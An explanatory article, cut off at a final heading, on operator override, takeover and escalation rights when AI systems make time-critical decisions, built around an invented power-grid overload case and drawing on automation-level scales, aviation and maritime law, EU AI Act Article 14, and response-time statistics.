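# Operator override, takeover and escalation rights when an AI system makes time-critical decisions

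## Why short deadlines make authority a problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps people run power grids, railways, aircraft, cars, industrial plants and weapons. Most decisions in these settings leave time for discussion, but some must be made within seconds or minutes. A lot then depends on what people agreed beforehand about whose command takes effect when the AI and the person in charge disagree, whether the AI may act while that person is still thinking, how control passes back to a person, and who else may take part in the decision. Engineers and regulators call these matters operator override, takeover and escalation.

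An invented case from a power grid control room combines them. A storm has knocked out one transmission line, and its load has moved to a neighbouring line, which now carries more current than it can safely carry for long. The current heats the line, making it expand and sag. A simple automatic protection device will disconnect it in 90 seconds. The power will then shift to lines already near their limits, and those may disconnect too. An AI system that monitors the grid proposes cutting the supply to a district of 40,000 homes. The operator on duty happens to know that the district's hospital has a backup generator under repair.

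The elements of this example are realistic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid engineers today look for a remedy by hand and check it in a simulation. Their options are switching lines, shifting generation, drawing on batteries and limiting consumption. The AI assistant that the industry proposes would recommend such actions in real time. The operator in the example has less than 90 seconds to act, because any remedy takes time to work.

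The operator may disagree with the AI and prefer to shift generation. Her command is an operator override if it replaces, reverses or stops the AI's decision. The grid company must decide beforehand whether she has final authority, meaning that her command prevails. But final authority is of little use if she needs three minutes to work out the alternative, because she then lacks effective control, the real ability to change the outcome in the time left. The software may also block her command or make it harder to carry out, which is called a machine override.

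The operator may also miss the deadline because she is on the telephone about the storm. The system then takes its default action, which has consequences even if the default is to wait. If the default is to cut off the district, the hospital loses power. If it is to wait, the protection equipment disconnects the line.

The operator may also want manual control. This is a takeover, the transfer of the running task from the AI to a person, and she would receive the task in the middle of an emergency. Or she may want to ask a superior before she blacks out 40,000 homes. This is escalation, passing a decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or capacity, and the line keeps heating while she waits for an answer. Mussi and colleagues report that grid rules name a lead operator in advance, by geographic responsibility or by escalation to management, but naming a leader does not determine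 what the AI should do until the leader answers.

The company cannot easily know before the storm whether its operator would cope, because severe overloads are too rare and too dangerous to serve as tests. It can rehearse them in a simulator, but must then show that success there predicts success in the control room.

### Who the operator is

For override and takeover, the operator is the person in charge of the process while it runs, although in the grid and railway business the word often means a company, such as the French grid company RTE. In a grid control room this person is an engineer, and on a railway it is a dispatcher who reroutes trains. Airlines, airports and air forces, among others, have a say in air traffic management, but Mussi and colleagues note that the final decision typically rests with one supervisor or controller. Pilots, drivers and clinicians are also operators,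 as are people who supervise vehicles remotely. The operator can also be beside the machine. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who stands next to a self-parking car and halts it while preschool children walk past.

Military usage separates commanders from operators, two roles that civilians tend to merge. A commander may authorise a weapon's use well in advance, while the operator is at the controls when there are only seconds to act. The US Department of Defense refers to both "commanders and operators" when it asks that weapons allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Its directive on autonomous weapons dropped the word "human" before "operator" in 2023, but the new text defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

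### Three modes of supervision

People in the field usually classify AI systems by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the AI cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI runs by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part during operation. This holds even when errors or unexpected events occur, according to *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications.

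Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, assign these modes to tasks in critical infrastructure. They keep humans out of the loop for balancing loads within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. They put a human on the loop for steady operation. Restoring service after an outage needs a human in the loop, since a mistake could do major harm. They add a fourth role, the human in command, who sets goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds in advance.

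The overloaded line is hard to sort this way. Cutting off a district is a high-consequence act, which is a reason to require approval, but it is also urgent, which is a reason to automate it. Both criteria come from the same list, and they conflict when there are only 90 seconds to act. Sharma and Pursiainen allow a system to switch between modes or run several at once, which is sensible, but somebody then has to decide what triggers the switch. Legal duties of human oversight, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, do not determine which mode to use either.

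The first two modes differ in an emergency because an operator who does not respond stops the AI when in the loop but lets it proceed when on the loop.

Monitoring is also more demanding than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. Herrmann argues that people who deal with many automated processes have neither the time nor the capacity to monitor each one continuously, and that an AI needing constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. Monitoring should happen on particular occasions, and intervention should remain an exception. That seems right for normal operation, but it depends heavily on whatever alerts the operator to the exception. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, observes that supervision works only if the operator can tell that intervention is necessary and can still reach a safe state.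 Its example is the safety driver in a self-driving car, who must recognise unsafe driving early enough to stop or avoid a collision.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) shows that the US does not require a human in the loop for military weapons, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The Department of Defense directive's category of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, explicitly includes operator-supervised ones (DefenseScoop, 2023). A weapon can therefore be both autonomous and supervised, but according to a July 2026 article in Just Security, people still routinely conflate the categories. Short deadlines partly explain the supervised mode. An older version of the directive allowed operator-supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks,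 though not to select humans as targets.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. The table shows it in the form now commonly used, with the overloaded line as the example.

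| Level | What the computer does | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds a remedy alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every available remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends cutting off the district |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It cuts off the district after a "yes" |
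| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It cuts off the district after 40 seconds unless it receives a "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It cuts off the district and reports at once |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Its own program determines whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It accepts no input from the operator |

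Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most for short deadlines. At level 5 the AI is ready to act but needs the operator's consent, an arrangement air traffic specialists call "management by consent". Its weakness is that the operator may be slow or absent. If the AI's proposal is right but the operator answers after two minutes, the line has already disconnected.

At level 6, a slow operator no longer blocks a good decision but can no longer stop a bad one, and the hospital can lose power because nobody objected within 40 seconds. Silence is also ambiguous, since the operator may agree, may still be thinking or may never have seen the message. Somebody also has to choose the 40 seconds. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, returned to this problem decades after the original scale. He wrote that if a person must perform some function within a well-defined time window, automation had better take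 control, at least to buy time for the person to recover. But he doubted whether designers could define such situations well, and asked how long the automation should wait. The line's 90-second countdown is unusually clear, whereas a controller watching two aircraft converge, with pilots who may or may not turn, has no such countdown.

At level 7 the operator learns of the decision after the fact and can only try to undo it. This is more serious when the action is irreversible, such as firing a shell, than when the grid company can reconnect a district it has cut off. An aviation example shows that the boundary between levels 6 and 7 can be unclear. Older equipment warns a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, while newer equipment takes control if the pilot does not react. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) places the newer equipment at level 7. To the pilot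 it looks closer to level 6, because there is a last chance to act before the machine does, although the pilot can only use it to pull up, not to veto the machine's action.

The scale has critics, including, in a way, Sheridan. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can sit at a different level in each. The AI in the control room might detect the overload and compute remedies without human help, yet need approval before it opens a switch, and a single number would not show that difference. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single scale "mind-limiting" because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. It proposes rating automation and human control separately, and recommends designs that score high on both.

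This is good advice for designers. An operator with a fast simulation, a clear display and three prepared remedies has both more control and more automation than one with only a meter. But it does not remove the conflict at the deadline. The district is either connected or not, so if the operator and the AI send opposite commands, only one can take effect. The old scale is still useful for that moment because it makes designers specify what happens on a "yes", on a "no" and on silence. It does not specify how long the window lasts or whether the operator may call anyone.

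### Learned AI and conventional automation

The protection equipment on the line is also automated, and hardly anyone disputes its authority. An engineer can specify on one page how much current, for how long, will make it disconnect, and a tester can check the device against that page. For the AI that picks a district, developers state a general aim and supply examples, and a training process derives the behaviour from those. As Adelard puts it, the training data is in effect the specification. Adelard adds that this comes from the nature of the task rather than from sloppy engineering. If someone could write down the correct answer for every state of the grid, conventional software would be enough.

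A learned model's errors are hard to foresee. Its output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so good results on two neighbouring test cases do not guarantee a good result in between. The model also tends to do best in situations that are common in its training data, and it is more likely to behave unexpectedly in rare ones, such as when another component has failed. A storm that knocks out a line creates such a situation and also leaves little time to decide. Developers can add simulated emergencies to the training data, which should help with the emergencies they anticipated.

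An AI may reach a good outcome by a route that no engineer would have taken, and Adelard warns that its first steps can look just like a malfunction. Suppose the AI chooses to disconnect a district on the far side of the city, and the operator sees no point in it. The AI may have made an error, or it may be responding to an effect of the power flows that she has not worked out. Overriding it would correct an error but would lose the best remedy if the AI is right, and she cannot tell within 90 seconds whether it is. Asking the AI for its reasons may not help. Adelard judges that current methods for explaining AI decisions do not produce explanations that are both correct and understandable to the operator.

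Retraining a model to repair a fault can alter its behaviour on unrelated inputs, removing some errors and introducing others. With conventional software, engineers can usually show that the rest still works as before after a repair. An operator who has learned over a year when to distrust the AI may therefore find part of that experience out of date after an update. Some systems keep learning while in use, though Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that these stay safe.

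Most of the best evidence on override and takeover comes from conventional automation, but a good deal of it should apply to AI systems because much of it concerns people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, particularly when designers leave that operator responsible for abnormal conditions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that varied the level of automation in a dynamic control task. The hope was that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and aware of what was going on. Neither problem depends on whether the software runs on written rules or a trained network, and people need time to notice, understand, decide and act in both cases.

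Older machines that followed written rules could also be hard to understand. In 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This caused the automatic throttle to switch to a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Each mode change followed from the design, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed this last one, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Sheridan recounts the accident, asks whether such complexity is too much for busy operators, and warns that they may need much longer to recover control than designers expect.

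He advises pilots and controllers to learn the logic by which the automation works, and to complain if they can't understand it. The older evidence is less reliable for learned models. The logic of an automatic throttle is documented, so a better manual or more training could have taught it to the Asiana crew, but a learned model has no equivalent document to study. This is also a problem for the usual methods of predicting human error, which require an accurate description of the system and of what counts as success or failure at each step. Figures for how often operators catch a machine's mistakes may not apply either, because they come from machines whose mistakes were more regular. Conventional automation also seldom proposed which of several districts should lose power. It held a line within limits or an aircraft at an altitude and left such choices to people, so there is less experience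 of operators contesting a machine's choice with only a minute left to act.

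## Final authority and the case for giving it to the operator

Final authority is the right to have one's command take effect when commands conflict. A company grants this right in its procedures, but its engineers may or may not build it into the software. Effective control depends on the circumstances at the time, not on procedures. Responsibility is distinct from both authority and control. A person is responsible for an outcome if others may call on her to answer for it, whether through blame, dismissal, prosecution or a claim for damages.

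Authority, control and responsibility mostly go together in a well-run control room, but a person can have any one of them without the others. Suppose the grid company lets its operator override the AI in every case, but a faulty display shows her the overload only four seconds before the line disconnects. She has final authority without control or responsibility, because she has too little time to change the outcome and no fair inquiry would blame her for it.

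A person can also have effective control without authority or responsibility. A technician on another job at a substation hears about the overload over the radio and could relieve the line by opening a switch in front of him. He has no authority to touch it, and nobody will hold him responsible for leaving it closed. Responsibility alone is the worst position to be in. An operator has it if the AI cuts off districts by itself and accepts no counter-command, yet company rules make her answerable for every disconnection during her shift.

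### The argument and its classic statement

The usual case for giving the operator final authority has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever answers for an outcome must be able to determine it.
2. The operator answers for the outcome.
3. The operator may know things that the AI does not.
4. So the operator must have the last word.

The premises about responsibility already imply that the operator must be able to determine the outcome. Strictly, this means she needs effective control, and final authority is only one part of that. If fairness to her were the only concern, the company could let the AI decide and excuse her from blame. The premise about knowledge adds a separate reason for her to decide, which is that what she knows can benefit the people in the district.

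The classic version of the argument for giving the operator final authority is in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991). Charles Billings, who worked at NASA, wrote it when airliners had recently acquired computers that could navigate, manage the engines and keep the aircraft within set limits. He assumed that the human operator would remain ultimately responsible for the safety of flight, and concluded that the operator must be in command.

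Most of the theory concerns what command requires. The pilot in command must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it, and this takes a continuing flow of information. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail. The automation therefore has to be predictable, since pilots notice faults by comparing what it does with what it normally does. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot as well, because people fail too. Finally, the pilot needs to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilot plans to do, because otherwise neither can distinguish the other's errors from intended actions.

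These conditions are hard to meet. A learned model that picks a district for reasons no engineer can follow is not predictable in Billings's sense. The operator who supervises it is therefore not fully in command by his standard, even if her company's procedures give her final authority.

Billings made an exception for situations that people had defined beforehand, in which automation could take command provided that the pilot could easily override it. He also wanted automation to justify its decisions on request, but recognised that a pilot may have no time to weigh a justification while the machine is avoiding terrain or another aircraft. He proposed supplying the information earlier, as collision-avoidance equipment does when it announces nearby traffic before calling for a manoeuvre. The AI in the control room could likewise show which districts it is considering, and why, as soon as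 the overload begins.

Dekker (2014), in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls how far Billings took the principle in air traffic management. Planners in the 1990s were enthusiastic about "free flight", in which aircraft would no longer follow fixed routes. They accepted that controllers could not detect every conflict among such routes and would have to rely on software. Billings objected that the controllers would still take the blame, and that nobody can be responsible for something without full authority over it. His argument counts against installing some systems at all. A drawback is that it might also rule out software that finds conflicts no controller would have seen.

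### Aircraft commanders and ship masters

Section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command both directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general operating rules as far as the emergency demands, and must send a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one. Billings described this authority as "essentially unlimited". The design is sensible for short deadlines because the pilot can act without waiting for permission and explain the decision later.

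In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett pointed out that the pilot in command, even a remote one, remains legally responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. She saw a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility. The rule entitles a pilot to disobey a controller or an airline manager, but it does not by itself ensure that the aircraft's software will carry out the pilot's commands.

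Maritime law has a similar tradition. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), neither the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" may prevent the master from taking a decision that is necessary for safety in the master's professional judgement. Under the international code for safe ship management, companies must state in writing that the master has overriding authority. These rules, too, protect the master against people, typically those ashore who worry about the schedule. They might not cover software that rejects a helm order, because software is not a person, although one could argue that the company that installed it is restricting the master through it.

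This tradition is harder to apply to ships without a crew. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Under the code, the master retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

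A master ashore depends on a data link. If the link fails while the ship is converging with a ferry, the master is still responsible and, by tradition, still has authority, but has no effective control of the ship. The position of people in remote operations centres is also unsettled. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) examines an advanced draft of the code, because the final text was not yet public in June 2026. Friedman found it unclear whether people must run remote operation or whether the systems on board and ashore may interact without human involvement. She also found a tension between the draft's definition of an autonomous ship, which operates without human assistance, and its requirement of human oversight and control. The draft notes this contradiction but does not elaborate on it. A mandatory code will need to specify whose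 decision prevails when the master, the remote operator and the ship's own system disagree.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act starts from the design of the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems and imposes duties mainly on the provider (the company that supplies the system) rather than the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The table applies each clause of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, to the overloaded line.

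| Clause | What it requires | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use | The operator needs a workable display, not only a record to read next morning |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | The danger to hospital patients counts |
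| 3 | Measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | The supplier might build a veto button, and the grid company might staff a second desk |
| 4(a) | People must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies | She knows that the AI is less dependable after several failures at once |
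| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She does not say "yes" just because the last fifty proposals were good |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "90%" is a probability or the load on a line |
| 4(d) | They must be able, in any particular situation, to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | She can refuse to cut off the district |
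| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the AI from opening switches |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum | Not applicable |

Clause 4(d) comes closest to granting the operator final authority, but paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph also requires the provider to make override possible, but doesn't specify how much time the operator must have to use it. Only paragraph 5 requires human approval before action is taken. An AI that cuts off the district unless the operator objects within 40 seconds could therefore satisfy the article if a court accepted 40 seconds as enough for effective oversight. The stop button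 in 4(e) is less useful for the grid than for a factory robot, because the line keeps heating after the AI stops.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticise the list in Article 14(4) for its uneven level of detail. It includes both a stop button, which is very concrete, and a proper understanding of the system's limits, which could mean almost anything. They also note that the clauses cover the system's output but not its input. This matters in the control room, where a failed sensor may explain a strange proposal better than anything in the model. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so the operator's standing within the company depends more on that provision than on Article 14.

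Companies do not have to comply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after it, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A grid company that installs its AI in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet Article 14.

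The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a system meant solely to optimise performance does not qualify. An AI that cuts power to districts to stop cascading failures presumably qualifies, but one that a supplier markets purely as a tool for cheaper power flows may not, even if operators come to depend on it in a storm.

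Many of the machines that have the least time to act fall outside the article. The Act excludes military systems. It leaves aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment largely to the laws for those sectors, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that machinery will still be protected, because the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

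### Responsibility without control

Many people find it intuitive that whoever answers for an outcome must be able to determine it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. This should worry a company that relies on its operators' sense of duty, although the finding concerns how people feel, not what they deserve.

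The principle that people should answer only for what they could have prevented seems right about blame, but it is false about paying for damage, because the law often makes people pay for what they could not prevent. An employer is commonly liable for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defect that no inspector could reasonably have caught on that particular item. These rules ensure that victims receive compensation, and they give organisations a reason to take care. So the fact that someone must pay does not imply that they must have had final authority.

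Institutions also break the principle where it does hold, by blaming operators for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technical system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where attention focused on the operators' errors although the machinery had confused them.

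Elish's cases are troubling precisely because they violate the principle, so they do not refute it. They do more to weaken the conclusion that the operator should have final authority, because a company can declare that she has the last word without changing the display, the staffing or the 90 seconds. After the blackout, it can point out that she was free to intervene, whereas an operator with no formal authority would at least have a clear defence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, regard this as the most serious danger of badly designed oversight, because it creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

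### Whether the operator has to answer for the outcome

Billings treated the operator's responsibility as an axiom, and civil aviation law supported him. But legislators can change the law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from many driving offences while an authorised vehicle is driving itself, and makes a company answerable for how the vehicle drives. If the driver is not held responsible for a decision, responsibility is no longer a reason to let the driver make it. Billings's reasoning has the same limit, since he rejected insubordinate machines on the condition that human operators "remain responsible for the outcome".

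Responsibility can also be shared among people with different roles. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time from developers who watch for declining performance over weeks and compliance staff who enforce legal duties. Only the person on shift can act before the line disconnects, so sharing responsibility does not settle who should prevail at that moment. It does mean that her part of the blame should be limited to the choices she still had when the problem reached her.

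### What the operator knows

Billings thought that people were indispensable because they pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. He cited the DC-10 that suffered a catastrophic engine failure near Sioux City in 1989, and argued that no computer could handle such varied conditions in real time. He was judging the computers of 1991, and much of what he said is out of date. AI systems now solve many unfamiliar problems, and solve some of them better than experts do.

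A narrower version of the premise still holds. The operator knows about the hospital's generator because a colleague mentioned it, but nobody has entered it in any database, and no AI, however capable, can take account of a fact it never receives. The company should reduce this advantage by giving the AI more information, but the operator will usually still know something the AI does not.

The AI also has information the operator lacks, such as how power will redistribute across hundreds of lines. So her own knowledge justifies giving her a say, but it justifies giving her the last word only if her corrections do more good than harm. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. In some studies operators caught a machine's errors. In others they relied on faulty outputs, or overrode accurate ones because they trusted their own judgement too much.

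In some of the experiments they report, the machine proposed a set of answers that contained the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The machine could act alone if the set held a single answer, and a person chose if it held several. For certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely. This is a reason not to give the operator unrestricted final authority, at least for problems that resemble those tasks. In the control room, though, the guarantee would apply only to situations covered by the AI's data, and the operator might have to choose an option outside the set to protect the hospital.

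A stronger objection is that people intervene worst when the situation is most urgent. An operator who may have been watching an uneventful screen for hours then has about a minute to understand a fault, judge a proposal and choose an alternative. Sterz and colleagues accept that a few seconds' warning can be too short for the operator to understand the situation, and that a very short window can make it impossible even to press the button. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that some systems run too fast for a person to supervise as they act, and that organisations sometimes include a human only as a formality. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan go further and dispute that the human should always have final authority.

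The objection holds for some deadlines but not as a general rule, because an operator who seems to need replacing sometimes only needs better information. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground declined sharply after airliners received ground proximity warnings in 1975. The equipment only warned the pilots, who kept control of the aircraft. He also describes two accidents in which crews apparently failed to check the aircraft's configuration before take-off and the warning system failed as well. A person and a machine can each be a poor backup for the other, especially if the person has come to rely on the machine.

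### Oversight rules that legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that they rely on people for oversight that, on the evidence, people cannot reliably provide. He argued that such rules can also make matters worse by changing which systems agencies adopt. Officials who worry that an algorithm makes mistakes require a human to review it, and this reassures everyone enough that the agency adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected. The mistakes still get through, and the reviewer is blamed for them.

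Green argues that an agency should have to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on their oversight. Green was writing about public administration, where a reviewer may have hours to read a file, but the argument also applies to pilots and grid operators. Their emergency training helps, but their shorter deadlines remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is time to look for other evidence. A grid company that cites its operator's final authority as a reason to install an AI should therefore have to show that she can use that authority within 90 seconds.

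### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues try to specify what such a demonstration would have to cover. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

**Causal power** is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The operator has it if her command can still reduce the load on the power line. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option, such as blacking out a different district, is still a real option.

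**Epistemic access** means that the operator knows enough about the situation she is deciding on. She must know that the line is overloaded, what she can do about it and roughly what will follow. Her knowledge can be imperfect as long as it is enough to achieve the purpose.

**Self-control** means that the operator can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Having to act quickly does not destroy it alone, because on this account someone who hits the stop button to save a colleague from a robot has made a real decision.

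**Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role, such as wanting to reduce the danger. An operator who mainly wants to avoid trouble may lack them, and her company can give her that motive. If she must file a report whenever she overrides the AI but never when she accepts its proposal, she may let a bad proposal through because she could not justify her doubt on paper.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so an overseer is effective when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This reverses Billings's argument, which assumes that the operator is responsible and infers that she must have authority. For Sterz and colleagues, she is morally responsible for preventing the harm only if she has the power, the knowledge and the self-control to do it, and a company cannot make her so by writing it into her job description.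 This answers Elish well because it explains why the person in the crumple zone does not deserve the blame. It also answers Green by replacing a vague promise of oversight with four claims that a regulator can check and may find false.

"Sufficient" knowledge and power are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. Their analysis is conceptual, with examples but no measured threshold, so someone still has to find out whether a trained operator can understand this overload in this control room in the time available. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses part of the practical side, using research into work design. It suggests that designers cannot stop a person with bad intentions, but can make the job satisfying enough to encourage good intentions.

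The conditions also do not determine who should have final authority when the operator fails to meet one of them. The company could give her earlier warnings, slow the process down, let the AI decide, or decline to use the system. Each option is defensible in some setting. The conditions do rule out changing nothing and still calling her the final authority.

### Liability when authority is only nominal

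Suppose the district loses power, a patient dies, and an inquiry finds that the operator had the right to override the AI but only four seconds in which to do it. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, she is not morally responsible for failing to stop the AI. They caution against applying their definition directly in law, because legal definitions of responsibility vary between countries and areas of law. Courts deciding negligence would often reach the same result, however, because they generally consider what a reasonable person in her position would have done, and a reasonable person could not have stopped the AI either.

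The patient's family still has a claim to compensation, and it makes sense to direct it at those who did have control. The supplier chose how long the window lasted and what the screen showed. The grid company chose how many people were on shift, how to train them and whether to buy the system. Once Articles 14 and 26(2) apply, a court could ask whether the supplier made effective oversight possible and whether the company gave its operator the training and support to exercise it. A failure by either would not automatically decide a civil claim, but it would be strong evidence of fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product, also supports a claim against the supplier. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer cannot use that mistake to reduce what it owes the victim.

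An operator who is never liable may stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, although it may also make them more stressed. This supports holding an operator liable, but only for what she could have done. If the first warning came ten minutes earlier and she ignored it, she had both authority and control at that point and should be liable for ignoring it. Investigators therefore need a record of when each warning reached her, which commands the system would still have accepted, and how long each command would have taken to work.

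Liability also affects what companies build. If a company can shift the cost of an accident to an operator who had only nominal authority, keeping her in that role is cheaper than giving her a better display or a colleague to help. If the company and its supplier bear the cost whenever her authority was only nominal, they have a financial reason to give her real authority or stop claiming that she has it.

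## Time available and time required

An operator who gets four seconds' warning has no real choice, while one who gets ten minutes usually does. To place the cases in between, engineers compare two quantities. The operator's right to decide is real only if

time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + margin

The four times after the inequality sign add up to the time required. If the inequality fails, the operator lacks effective control. She may lack it even when the inequality holds, because she also needs a display she can read and a command the system will accept.

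Time available runs from the first usable sign of the hazard to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Both points are easy to misjudge. If the overload begins ten seconds before any alarm shows it, the operator cannot use those ten seconds. If harm would occur 90 seconds after the warning and a switch needs ten seconds to relieve the line, she has only 80 seconds in which to act. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends finding the time available by modelling the fault and the equipment's response to it. The time required comes from analysing the task and from simulating or observing people who carry it out.

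Time to notice runs from when the signal appears until the operator attends to it. A control room can log when an alarm sounds and when she acknowledges it, although people sometimes silence an alarm without taking it in. Time to diagnose is how long she needs to work out what is wrong and what will follow. Time to decide is how long she needs to choose a remedy. An observer can hardly separate diagnosing from deciding, since both happen in her head, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines them as "diagnosis time".

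In the NRC's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), the time to act includes fetching tools and procedures, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. The time margin covers whatever the measurements left out.

### The control room case and the trouble with averages

Suppose the grid company rehearses the overload with many operators and finds that half of them respond within 60 seconds. Response times usually have a long tail, because none can be less than zero but some are minutes longer than the median. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 60 seconds and the log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.5, about two thirds of operators respond in 36 to 99 seconds.

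The share who miss a deadline of D seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(D/60)/0.5), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For a 90-second deadline, ln(1.5)/0.5 is 0.81, so 21% miss it.

| Deadline | Share of operators who miss it |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% |
| 80 seconds | 28% |
| 90 seconds | 21% |
| 120 seconds | 8% |
| 180 seconds | 1.4% |

The average response time in this example is 68 seconds, which is 22 seconds less than the 90 available, yet one operator in five responds too late. The average doesn't show this because fast responses offset slow ones in the calculation. In practice, a 30-second response on Monday does not prevent a district from losing power when an operator responds too late on Tuesday.

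The spread of times matters as much as the median. With the median still at 60 seconds, 5% miss the 90-second deadline if the log standard deviation is 0.25, and 31% miss it if the log standard deviation is 0.8. The company should therefore find out how long the slowest few per cent take. Reducing failures to 1% in the original example would require a deadline of 192 seconds, more than three times the median.

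The company should also find out why response times vary. If the same people are always slow, training or a different roster may help. If everybody is occasionally slow because of a telephone call or a second alarm, the company has to change the job or the equipment. Rehearsals tend to make response times look shorter than they are in normal work, because operators who know that a test is coming are already watching the screen.

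### Time rules in nuclear power

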